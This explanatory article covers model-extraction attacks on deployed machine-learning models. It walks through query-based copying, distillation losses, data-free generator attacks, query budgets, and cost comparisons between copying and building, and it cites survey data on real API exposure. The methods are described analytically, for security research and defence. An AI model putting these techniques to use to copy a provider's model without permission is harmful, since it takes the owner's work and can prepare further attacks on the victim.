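# When stealing a deployed AI model is worthwhile: small task-specific models and large foundation models

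## What it means to steal a deployed model

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model using only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. The attacker queries a company's deployed model, such as a spam filter, a classifier of skin lesions or a chatbot, and trains their own model on the answers. Earlier researchers had recovered simple linear classifiers this way, but the subject took its present form when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models running on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. Ten years later, AI companies are openly disputing the copying of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Whether an attacker gains anything by copying depends on what the model does, what the attacker wants from it and what a substitute would cost, and the answers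 differ a good deal between a small model with one task and a large model with many.

### Models, queries and files

A trained model is a mathematical function. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image or the word counts of an email, and returns an output $f(x)$. Designers choose the general shape of the function, and training sets the numbers inside it, which go by the name of parameters or weights. Logistic regression is one of the simplest cases. For an input of $d$ numbers it returns the probability

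$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $\beta$ is one number more. A spam filter of this kind that counts 1,000 different words has 1,001 parameters. The largest language models are functions with learned parameters too, but their parameter files run to terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, in its study of how to secure them.

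The victim model is the deployed model that someone tries to copy. Companies usually keep the model file on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive an output. Each exchange is a query. Some APIs return only a hard label, the model's top answer ("spam"). Others return a soft label, the full list of probabilities (0.93 spam, 0.07 not spam). Some return something in between, such as the top five answers with their scores, and a few expose the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

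A small model can take far fewer queries to copy if the API returns probabilities instead of only labels. For the logistic regression above, an attacker who receives the probability $p$ can compute $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $w\cdot x+\beta$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters, and $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues extracted one logistic regression from Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Decision trees have no such equations, so they used a different method to extract one from BigML, with 1,150 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The originals were stand-ins that the researchers had trained in their own accounts on public data. The attacks also worked on models that returned only labels, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

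Weight theft means taking the parameter file itself, by breaking into a network, recruiting an insider or reading it off a device. RAND listed 38 routes to a frontier model's weights, most of them familiar from ordinary espionage and hacking, such as stolen credentials, unpatched software, bribery and compromised suppliers. The list also includes model extraction and model distillation, so RAND's notion of theft is broader than the one used here. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, uses the narrower definition, in which direct theft means taking the stored file and extraction works only through the prediction interface.

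Stealing a model's file and extracting a copy from its answers give the attacker different things. The stolen file is the victim model itself, and the thief needs only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) to run it. An extracted copy is an approximation, and someone has to measure how good it is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights are a discrete file that a company can centralise and lock away. But a company that sells its model's answers cannot lock those away too.

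### A basic extraction, step by step

Most extraction attacks on neural networks follow one procedure, which Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, call the canonical approach:

1. Gather inputs. The attacker collects unlabelled examples, preferably in-distribution data, meaning inputs of the kind the victim was trained on and is used for.
2. Query the victim with them, up to the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can afford to send.
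3. Record the answers. Each input together with its answer is now a labelled training example.
4. Train the copy on these examples until it gives similar answers.

Stealing a model saves the attacker from labelling data, often an expensive part of building a model, and the saving can be large. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier of small photographs that was right 95.75% of the time after training on 50,000 labelled images. Their copy reached 93.3% with 4,000 queries. The experiment generously assumed that the attacker had the victim's training images without the labels, and the training method also learned from the images the attacker never sent as queries.

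Training the copy usually means distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The standard version comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a logit $z_i$ for each possible answer and turns the logits into probabilities with a formula that has an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$q_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

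Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a BMW and gives the logits 5 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and −1 for "carrot". At the normal temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At a temperature of 4 they become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The order is unchanged, but the model's view that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot is now big enough to influence training. Write $p$ for the probabilities of the model being copied, $q$ for those of the copy and $y$ for the correct label. The distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

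$$L=\alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big),\qquad H(a,b)=-\sum_i a_i\log b_i$$

The first term penalises the copy for differing from the other model's softened answers, the second for differing from the correct answers, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which scales the first term's training signal by roughly $1/T^2$.

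An extraction attacker seldom has correct labels, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the second term drops out. The attacker doesn't need the logits either, because raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives exactly the softened distribution. Jagielski and colleagues used this form. With hard labels, the temperature has no effect because raising 0 or 1 to the power $1/T$ leaves it unchanged, so the loss reduces to the ordinary one for training on labels.

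Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits illustrate how much information soft labels carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A small network made 146 when trained in the normal way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer, so the small network never saw one in training. After they adjusted a single number, the network's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. They owned both networks and had every probability at full precision. Much of the information was in probabilities around one in a million, which an API would remove by rounding its scores to two decimals.

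Distillation is not in itself theft, but it becomes extraction when the owner of the model forbids it. The loss function is the same whether a company is shrinking its own model or a rival is copying it. Hinton and colleagues, then at Google, developed distillation to make the company's own models cheaper to run. In one test they distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one, which classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, against 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained normally. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's models, yet it calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The US security agencies' advisory of September 2026 on the same subject also recognises it as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and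 CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

### Three definitions of a successful copy

Nobody can recover a neural network's exact weights from its answers alone. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them. Jagielski and colleagues therefore set out three goals that an attacker could in principle reach, and most later work has adopted their terms. Let $f$ be the victim and $\hat f$ the copy, and let $\arg\max$ denote the answer with the highest probability.

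Functional equivalence is the most demanding goal. The copy must give the same output as the victim on every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send:

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

Fidelity extraction asks for the same answers, mistakes included, on inputs drawn from some distribution $D_F$ that the attacker cares about. The attacker tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\arg\max \hat f(x)=\arg\max f(x)\big]$$

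Measured on a set of test inputs, this is the agreement between copy and victim.

Accuracy extraction asks for correct answers on the task, where $D_A$ is the distribution of real inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\arg\max \hat f(x)=y\big]$$

The victim model does not appear in this last formula. It only supplies training labels, and a copy that outperforms it counts as a success.

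A small example separates the goals. A victim classifies 100 test inputs and gets 5 wrong. Three attackers each make a copy.

| Copy | Accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the victim's 5 errors | 100% | 95% |
| Repeats the victim's 5 errors exactly | 95% | 100% |
| Makes 5 errors of its own, on other inputs | 95% | 90% |

The copy that corrects the victim's errors is the best at the task, while the copy that repeats them is the best replica. The copy that makes its own errors is exactly as accurate as the victim but disagrees with it on one input in ten. More generally, if the victim's error rate is $e_f$ and the copy's is $e_{\hat f}$, their agreement can lie anywhere between $1-e_f-e_{\hat f}$ and $1-|e_f-e_{\hat f}|$, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how similar two models are.

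Perfect agreement on 100 inputs does not establish functional equivalence either. A copy that disagreed with the victim on 3% of all such inputs would still match it on all 100 about one time in twenty. Natural test data can also miss unusual inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, notes that a copied decision tree can score well on such data even when the data never reaches whole branches of the original. Tramèr and colleagues had guarded against this by also measuring agreement on inputs drawn at random from the entire input space.

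Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely the four-step procedure can replicate a model, using the victim's exact training images and training recipe, which no real attacker would have. The victim, a classifier of clothing pictures, was about 90% accurate. The copy's agreement with it reached only 93.4% on test images and about 60% on random noise. Fixing the random choices made during training raised agreement on test images to just 93.7%, because the order in which graphics chips carry out their arithmetic still varies from run to run. Retraining evidently produces a similar model rather than an exact replica. To get functional equivalence, they had to drop training and compute the weights directly, by finding the inputs at which single units of the network switch on or off. That worked for networks with one hidden layer and outputs at very high numerical precision. They also proved that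 extracting a functionally equivalent copy is infeasible in the worst case. Some networks only 30 units wide, specially constructed for the proof, would take on the order of $10^{24}$ queries on ordinary 8-bit images.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, argue that even high agreement between a stolen copy and its victim shows less than people assume. They extracted copies of models trained on US census data and generated thousands of slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. On the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000, some variants contradicted the original copy on 8 to 10% of people, though all of them matched the victim about equally well overall. They also report that between 20% and 100% of people received conflicting predictions from at least two models in a set, but this is weaker evidence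 because one differing variant in a set of 5,000 is enough to produce a conflict. Disagreement among variants is a serious limitation for an attacker who needs to know what the victim will decide about a particular person. It matters little to an attacker who only wants mostly correct answers, unless the errors fall on a group of customers who will notice.

Large language models need a looser definition of agreement, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Accuracy and fidelity are still separate goals. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six attacks, each limited to 1,000 queries. The attack whose copy came closest to the victim's text did not produce the most capable copy, and an attack with nearly the best task scores had the lowest fidelity.

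### What the attacker wants it for

Jagielski and colleagues trace these goals to two motives, theft of value and reconnaissance. In theft, the attacker wants to use or sell the model's capabilities without paying for them. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the victim, such as evading a filter or finding out whose data the model was trained on.

A thief wants an accurate copy. In the example above, they would choose the correcting copy and would have no reason to pay for extra queries just to reproduce the victim's mistakes. Someone planning a further attack would choose the repeating copy because they want those mistakes. If a spam filter wrongly lets 5 messages in 100 through, a copy that catches all 5 filters spam better but is less useful for learning how the original behaves. Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy the easiest of the three goals,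 so a thief's task is generally easier than an attacker's.

Tramèr and colleagues had already named three purposes that fit this division: avoiding query charges, uncovering training data and evading detection. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) credits them with the first study of accuracy extraction, although their stated aim was close to 100% agreement with the original model. The distinction hardly mattered for the tiny models of 2016, because an attacker who can solve for every parameter gets both accuracy and fidelity.

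### What kind of model, and what kind of attacker

Models in use today differ in how well defined their job is. A task-specific model is built for one narrow purpose, so there is one natural set of inputs to test it on, and "accurate" has a clear meaning. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. It has no single task distribution $D_A$, so an attacker has to choose which abilities to copy, such as programming or translation, and the copy can succeed at those while lacking nearly all the others. A fine-tuned model falls between the two, because it is a foundation model trained further for a narrower job. If the starting model is public, as Jagielski and colleagues note is true of many image classifiers and language systems, the attacker can start from the same model and presumably needs the victim only for what the extra training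 added.

Claims that a model "can be stolen" mean little without a threat model, a statement of what sort of attacker one has in mind. It has five parts:

- Who the attacker is. RAND sorts attackers into five levels by resources, the highest being the best-funded operations of states.
- What they want, which decides whether accuracy or fidelity is the right measure.
- What they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, speaks of white-box attacks when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks when they have little or none, and grey-box attacks in between, for instance when they know the architecture but not the parameters.
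- What access they have: hard labels, soft labels or something richer, and which inputs the API will accept.
- What they can spend, in queries and also in computing power, data and skilled labour.

Researchers often don't state a threat model. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments, because only a small fraction of the papers spelled one out. Researchers cover the attacker's spending least thoroughly. They normally report it as a number of queries, which lets them compare attacks but, as Oliynyk and colleagues concede, is hard to interpret in a real-world setting.

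## When copying a model is cheaper than building one

To interpret a query count, an attacker has to put a price on it and compare the total with the cost of getting a similar model some other way. Someone acting purely for gain should copy a model only if

$$V_{\text{copy}}-\big(C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{queries}}+C_{\text{training}}+C_{\text{risk}}\big)\;>\;\max_{a}\,(V_a-C_a)$$

The terms are:

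- $V_{\text{copy}}$, the copy's worth to the attacker over its useful life, after the cost of running it.
- $C_{\text{data}}$, the cost of getting inputs to send to the victim.
- $C_{\text{queries}}$, the number of queries times the price of each.
- $C_{\text{training}}$, the computing power and skilled labour that go into training the copy, including failed attempts.
- $C_{\text{risk}}$, the expected legal and detection cost. In the simplest case this is $qL$, where $q$ is the probability that the owner notices and acts, and $L$ is the resulting loss, such as a closed account or a lawsuit.
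- $V_a-C_a$, the value of an alternative $a$ minus its full cost. The alternatives are to build a model, license one, keep paying for the API, download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), or do nothing, which is worth zero.

The cost of getting a substitute matters as much as the cost of extraction. Even a $50 extraction loses money if a free open-weight model does the job equally well, but a very expensive extraction can be worthwhile when nobody sells or publishes a substitute.

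### The labelling-oracle argument

The most thorough case that extraction seldom pays comes from Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, who think that researchers often exaggerate the threat because the attacker's costs are close to the victim's own. They use a shorter inequality. A builder collects $n$ examples at a cost of $c$ each and pays $p$ to have each one labelled. An attacker collects $n_a$ inputs at $c_a$ each and pays the victim $p_a$ per query. Copying is cheaper if

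$$n_a\,(p_a+c_a)\;<\;n\,(p+c)$$

This is the longer inequality with several terms cancelled. It assumes that the copy is worth as much as a home-built model, that both cost the same to train, that the attacker faces no legal risk, and that building is the only alternative. These assumptions mostly favour the attacker, so an attack that fails this shorter inequality will usually fail the longer one too, at least if the attacker only wants accuracy.

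The attacker can try to send fewer inputs than the builder labelled, or to use cheaper ones, such as unrelated pictures from the internet. Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker generally can't do both at once.

They explain why with a model that decides whether a point lies above or below a line $y=\alpha x$. Real users only send points with $x$ between 20 and 80, but the attacker doesn't know this. If the same line applies from 0 to 100, the attacker has one parameter to estimate and needs just two data points, which can come from anywhere in that range. A query at $x=5$, which no user would send, is as informative as one at $x=50$.

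Now suppose that the boundary follows a different line in each of the two outer regions. Each new line has a slope and an intercept, so there are $1+2\times2=5$ parameters, and the attacker needs at least 6 points. With two lines in each outer region there are $1+4\times2=9$ parameters, and the minimum is 10 points. The model does exactly the same job for its users in all three cases. An attacker who knew the useful range would still need only two points, while one who doesn't has to spend queries learning boundaries that are of no use. (The counts are idealised, since a real label reveals only which side of the line a point is on.)

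Cheap, irrelevant inputs therefore help in copying a model only if its behaviour on them reflects its behaviour on real inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether this is true of real neural networks.

### What an attacker gets with some of the right data

Shafran and colleagues ran their main experiments on two public benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave a simulated attacker a random share of the victim model's training inputs, without the labels. The attacker sent these inputs to the victim model, received a probability for each class and trained a copy on the results.

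| Share of the victim's training inputs | Accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy | Accuracy of the MNLI copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| (The victim itself) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

An attacker with a tenth of the data avoids nine-tenths of the labeling, but the CIFAR-10 copy makes almost five times as many errors as the victim model. With half the data, it still makes nearly twice as many. The MNLI copies lose much less accuracy.

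They then repeated the training with the victim's hard labels, and again with the true labels from the original dataset. All three versions were almost equally accurate, and the copy did not learn faster from the victim's answers than from the true labels. They call the victim a "labeling oracle" because it only supplies labels for data the attacker already has. Anyone who could buy those labels elsewhere would get much the same model without an attack.

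In this comparison, the attacker queried the victim with the victim's own training examples, which probably makes soft labels look less useful than they are. Networks of this size usually fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the victim's top answer is nearly always the true label, with a probability close to 1. The three kinds of label therefore hardly differ. New inputs would produce a few more wrong labels, but also more informative probabilities. Hinton and colleagues got a large gain from soft labels, although they owned the larger network.

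Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels (class probabilities) helped mainly when the attacker had little suitable data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images plus images of random noise, a copy trained on hard labels reached 26.43% accuracy, and one trained on soft labels reached 47.24%. With 10% of the images, the accuracies were 81.31% and 82.56%.

With 4,000 queries, Jagielski and colleagues' attack produced a far better CIFAR-10 copy than Shafran and colleagues' attacker got from 5,000, but the copy also learned from the remaining training images without labels. A builder could use the same method with 4,000 bought labels, so it lowers the cost of both copying and building, and the attacker still needs the images.

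Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help much either. Picking the most informative examples to label is a long-studied problem in machine learning, called active learning. According to Shafran and colleagues, the best methods improve results on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% when 5% of the data is labeled, and by up to 5% when 10% is. They therefore suspect that reports of complex models extracted with one or two thousand queries mostly reflect the quality of the attacker's starting data.

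Models for some easy tasks can be copied with little data. An attacker with 5% of the training data could copy a model that reads house numbers in photographs (the SVHN benchmark) and one that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2). Shafran and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with 18, 34 and 50 layers about equally easy to copy. That is a narrow range of sizes, and all three models had similar accuracy, but the result suggests that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of parameters when the attacker wants a model for only one task.

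### Copying without any of the right data

An attacker without suitable inputs can query the victim model with a substitute dataset. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how much the copy's accuracy depends on the dataset chosen. Their CIFAR-10 victim was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs from the same source, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Images of house numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits 37.2%. A second victim, trained on house numbers, was much easier to copy, and even random inputs produced a copy that was over 84% accurate. Truong and colleagues conclude that for a complex task, extraction with a good substitute dataset may cost nearly as much as training from scratch.

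They then did without a dataset altogether. In data-free extraction, a second network called a generator, $G$, turns random noise $z$ into images to send to the victim. The generator and the copy $\hat f$ play against each other:

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_i \big|v_i(G(z))-s_i(G(z))\big|\Big]$$

Here $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the logits of the victim and the copy for class $i$, and the attacker reconstructs the victim's logits from its probabilities. Training adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement and the generator to produce images that increase it, so the queries keep shifting to images on which the two models still disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how small changes to an image would affect the victim's output. Without the victim's parameters, they can only estimate this by sending the victim altered versions of the image, which takes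 more queries.

The attack took 2 million queries to copy the house-number model, and the copy reached 0.99 times the victim's accuracy. For CIFAR-10 it took 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the original training set, and the copy reached 0.92 times the victim's accuracy. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) lists the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy as 88.10%, and the copy made more than two and a half times as many errors as the victim.

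Later attacks need fewer queries, but still far more than 50,000. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) still treats 20 million queries as the common setting for CIFAR-10, but reports little improvement beyond 10 million. *CaBaGe* (2024) matched the best earlier attack with about a fifth fewer queries when the victim model returned probabilities. When the victim returned only labels, CaBaGe needed 6.32 million queries to match the earlier result for that setting. All these attacks also assume that the service will classify millions of strange synthetic images.

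### A test with altered answers

Shafran and colleagues investigated why irrelevant queries sometimes work. Extra queries from other sources improved a CIFAR-10 attacker's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% when it had half. Following the logic of the linear example, they suspected that the victim's answers to irrelevant inputs revealed how it behaved on real ones. To test this, they built a victim whose answers to unfamiliar inputs were useless.

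For each input, the system softened the victim model's probabilities with a temperature of 2. If the highest was above a threshold, it returned the real answer; otherwise, it returned a plausible but false list of probabilities, chosen so that similar inputs got similar false answers. The false decision boundaries were about as smooth as the real ones, and an attacker could not easily tell them apart.

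The attacks became much less effective. The copies' accuracy fell towards what an attacker could get without extra queries, and sometimes below it. The copies also agreed with the false answers more often than chance would explain, so they had used some of their capacity to learn them.

However, the system also gave false answers to many genuine inputs, and at the stricter thresholds this ruined the victim:

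| Threshold | Genuine CIFAR-10 inputs with false answers | Victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Victim's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% | 32.1% |

The victim model in the bottom rows is too inaccurate to sell, and an attack on a model that is right 2.3% of the time is bound to fail. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that lenient thresholds, which leave the victim usable, barely affect the attacker. They present the system as a test of their hypothesis, not as a defence. The test does support the idea that attackers rely on informative answers to irrelevant inputs. But ordinary deployed models give such answers, so attackers can usually keep relying on them.

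The effect was also weaker for text. Strings of random real words and sentences from Wikipedia share much of their vocabulary with the MNLI sentences, and the victim often assigned them high probabilities too. Text similar enough to be useful is easy to find, whereas random images are a poor substitute for photographs.

Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region where the CIFAR-10 victim's answers are useful. They count an answer as useful if its softened probability exceeds 90%. The estimate needs particular caution because it depends almost entirely on the temperature used for softening. Without softening, the same method gives 59%.

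### What 20 million queries cost

Shafran and colleagues estimate the costs in their short inequality. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the test set, would have cost $2,000 at Google's rates or $2,400 at Amazon's. They treat the images as free, since anyone can collect similar ones online. Data-free extraction with 20 million queries is therefore cheaper than labelling only if a query costs less than $0.00012. (They attribute this figure to Google's prices, but it uses Amazon's total. Google's total gives $0.0001.) An attacker with 5% of the data needs only 3,000 queries, so they break even at 80 cents per query.

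AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* list current prices for automatically labeling an image. These are a reasonable guide to the cost of a simple image query, although neither service is a CIFAR-10 classifier. For comparison, AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* gives an example of human labeling with a service fee of 3 cents per item plus 1.2 cents for each of three reviewers.

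| What the money buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for 50,000 images, at the older prices | 50 × $35 (Google) or 50,000 × $0.04 (Amazon) | $1,750–2,000 |
| Human labels for 50,000 images, three reviewers each | 50,000 × ($0.03 + 3 × $0.012) | $3,300 |
| 20 million queries to Amazon's service in one month | 1m × $0.001 + 4m × $0.0008 + 15m × $0.0006 | $13,200 |
| 20 million queries to Google's service in one month | about 5m × $0.0015 + 15m × $0.001 | about $22,500 |
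| 6.32 million queries to Amazon's service | 1m × $0.001 + 4m × $0.0008 + 1.32m × $0.0006 | about $5,000 |
| 50,000 queries to Amazon's service | 50,000 × $0.001 | $50 |

At these prices, the data-free attack costs at least four times as much as human labels and produces a worse model. Even at 6.32 million queries, it costs about one and a half times as much. Anyone who expects to classify fewer than 20 million images would also do better to send them to the service, whose answers are more accurate than the copy's.

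Copying is cheaper for an attacker who already has the images. Shafran and colleagues are right that the victim model is only a source of labels, but it labels the images for $50, while people charge $3,300.

The $3,250 saving may not justify the attack, since a 1% chance of losing $325,000 would cancel it out. The saving is also small next to the running costs of a business that would want such a model. In an example on Amazon's price list, a company classifies 440,000 images a day with its own custom model for about $180 a day, compared with about $300 for the general service. At a saving of $120 a day, the company would recover the full $3,300 cost of human labels in about four weeks, so copying a model instead of building one is worth about a month of those savings. Training adds little to the cost of building, since AWS charges $1 per hour to train a custom image model and 90% of these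 models need less than 24 hours.

The market for labels has changed since Shafran and colleagues wrote. The 1.2-cent reviewers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs*. Amazon's labelling service, which they priced, stopped taking new customers in July, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. A buyer now has to use a specialist vendor or their own staff, and may pay more.

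But they can also use a general-purpose model. Until the end of 2026, Google Cloud is offering Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models, at a promotional price of $0.375 per million input tokens (pieces of text or image) for work that isn't urgent. If an image and its instructions take 1,000 tokens, the input for 50,000 images costs about $19, and one-word answers add little to that. For everyday categories like cats and lorries, there is hardly any reason to copy a specialised classifier.

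### Testing the premises

Put as a chain of premises, the argument that extraction seldom pays runs as follows:

1. The attacker wants an accurate model.
2. To get one with a reasonable number of queries, they need inputs like those the victim was trained on.
3. For such inputs, the victim provides a label and nothing more.
4. Equally good labels are for sale at a similar price.
5. Copying therefore costs about as much as building.

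The best-supported claim is that attackers need suitable inputs. Attackers without them needed millions of queries on CIFAR-10, and unrelated images made poor substitutes. The exceptions are easy tasks and, to some extent, text. How much this matters depends on the attacker. An outsider who wants to copy a classifier of medical scans may have no scans, but a rival hospital group has plenty, so its $C_{\text{data}}$ is close to zero and it only has to pay for labels to build a training set. A regular customer of the victim has already sent suitable inputs and paid for the answers in the ordinary course of business, so a training set costs them nothing extra. For that customer, both $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{queries}}$ drop out of the inequality, leaving only training and risk.

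Labels are cheap for everyday photographs but not for data that needs specialist judgement, as Shafran and colleagues concede, giving medical data as their example. If an expert charges $5 to label a scan, 50,000 labels cost $250,000, and an attacker who has the scans would save money at any query price below $5. Even data-free extraction might become competitive if the attacker can accept the loss of accuracy and the task is no harder than CIFAR-10. At $13,200 for 20 million queries, it costs less than 50,000 human labels once each label costs more than about 26 cents. However, a specialist service would probably charge more than a tenth of a cent per query. At 5 cents each, 20 million queries would cost $1 million.

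The claim that the victim provides only a label comes from experiments on classification, and Shafran and colleagues limit it to that setting. A language model's answer can be an essay, a program or a step-by-step solution, and the attacker can train on all of it. There is no cheap market for human-written versions of these. Since December 1, 2026, Google Cloud has charged $20 per million output tokens for its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon, so a 1,000-token solution costs 2 cents, while a person able to write it might need an hour. The gap between the price of a query and the price of a human answer is far larger than it is for image labels. The labelling-oracle argument therefore doesn't apply in its original form, because labelling services don't sell this kind of output. The attacker still has to consider alternatives, above all an open-weight model that writes nearly as good an answer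 for the cost of running it.

Finally, the argument assumes that the attacker wants accuracy. Shafran and colleagues explicitly set aside fidelity extraction. For an attacker who wants to know which messages a particular spam filter lets through, better labels from elsewhere are no use, and neither is building, licensing or downloading a different filter. The right-hand side of the inequality may then be close to zero, and the attack is worthwhile whenever the information is worth more than it costs to get.

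## How published attacks compare with real deployed systems

The price of a query matters only if outsiders can send queries. Researchers usually attack a model they trained themselves on a public dataset, and they also choose the query limit. Someone who wants to copy a company's model can use only the access that company exposes.

The best evidence on what companies expose is the survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who build AI systems answered its anonymous questionnaire. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, social media and online communities, and excluded people who only worked with products like ChatGPT. About half had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. This is a reasonable sample for small models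 built in-house, though it leans towards Europe and North America and is now three years old.

### How many queries a system accepts

Of the whole sample, 35.3% said outsiders could both send inputs to their model and see its outputs, which an ordinary extraction attack requires. About another tenth let outsiders see outputs but not choose the inputs, a situation researchers have hardly studied. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could also get the model itself, so they would have no reason to extract it.

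Respondents also said how many queries an outsider could send. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with the number of queries used in 40 published papers on model stealing:

| Number of queries | Respondents whose system allows it | Papers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
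| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| (No answer) | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers assume too many queries, since 25 of the 40 papers assume between 100 and 100,000 but only 12.2% of respondents' systems have a limit in that range. This comparison somewhat understates how many systems the attacks would work on, because an attack that needs 10,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, and unlimited systems are as common in the sample as systems with a limit below 100. If unlimited systems are included, about a quarter of the respondents' systems would allow an attack that needs 1,000 queries, and about a sixth would allow one that needs 100,000. The bigger obstacle for attackers is that more than a third of the systems accept no outside queries.

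Some companies may have no query limit because they haven't needed one yet. Oliynyk and colleagues point to a monitoring method that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. They doubt that data-free attacks, which need millions of queries, are a practical threat to models that perform complex tasks.

A limit of 100 queries protects some models much better than others. Just over half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, whereas a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, so query counts from image research are a poor guide to models with such small inputs. An attacker who gets exact probabilities could extract a logistic regression with 50 inputs within the limit, but a neural network with the same 50 inputs could take far more queries. The survey results don't show how many respondents ran models as simple as logistic regression. Grosse and colleagues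 found no significant relationship between the size of a model's inputs and the number of queries allowed, so there is no sign that companies set limits according to how easily someone could copy the model.

### What the attacker knows

In many published attacks, the attacker has some of the victim's own training data, or more data from the same source. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. But a private dataset can still come from public sources. Among respondents with private training data, 47.1% used no public data, while 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An outsider could probably gather inputs similar to those used by the 17.4%.

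Researchers also differ on whether they assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture. This knowledge seems to matter most when the attacker has no suitable data. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a data-free attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier from the ResNet family. A copy from the same family was 87.4% accurate, while copies from two other families reached only 75.2% and 73.9%. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave their attacker 25,000 real images of the right kind, from the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark. A copy with exactly the victim's architecture reached 61.0%, and one from a different family reached 60.1%. The experiments differ in other ways, but an attacker with good data apparently loses little by guessing the architecture wrong. Attackers may also be able to guess it right, because 48.1% of the survey's respondents said they take a third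 party's model and fine-tune it.

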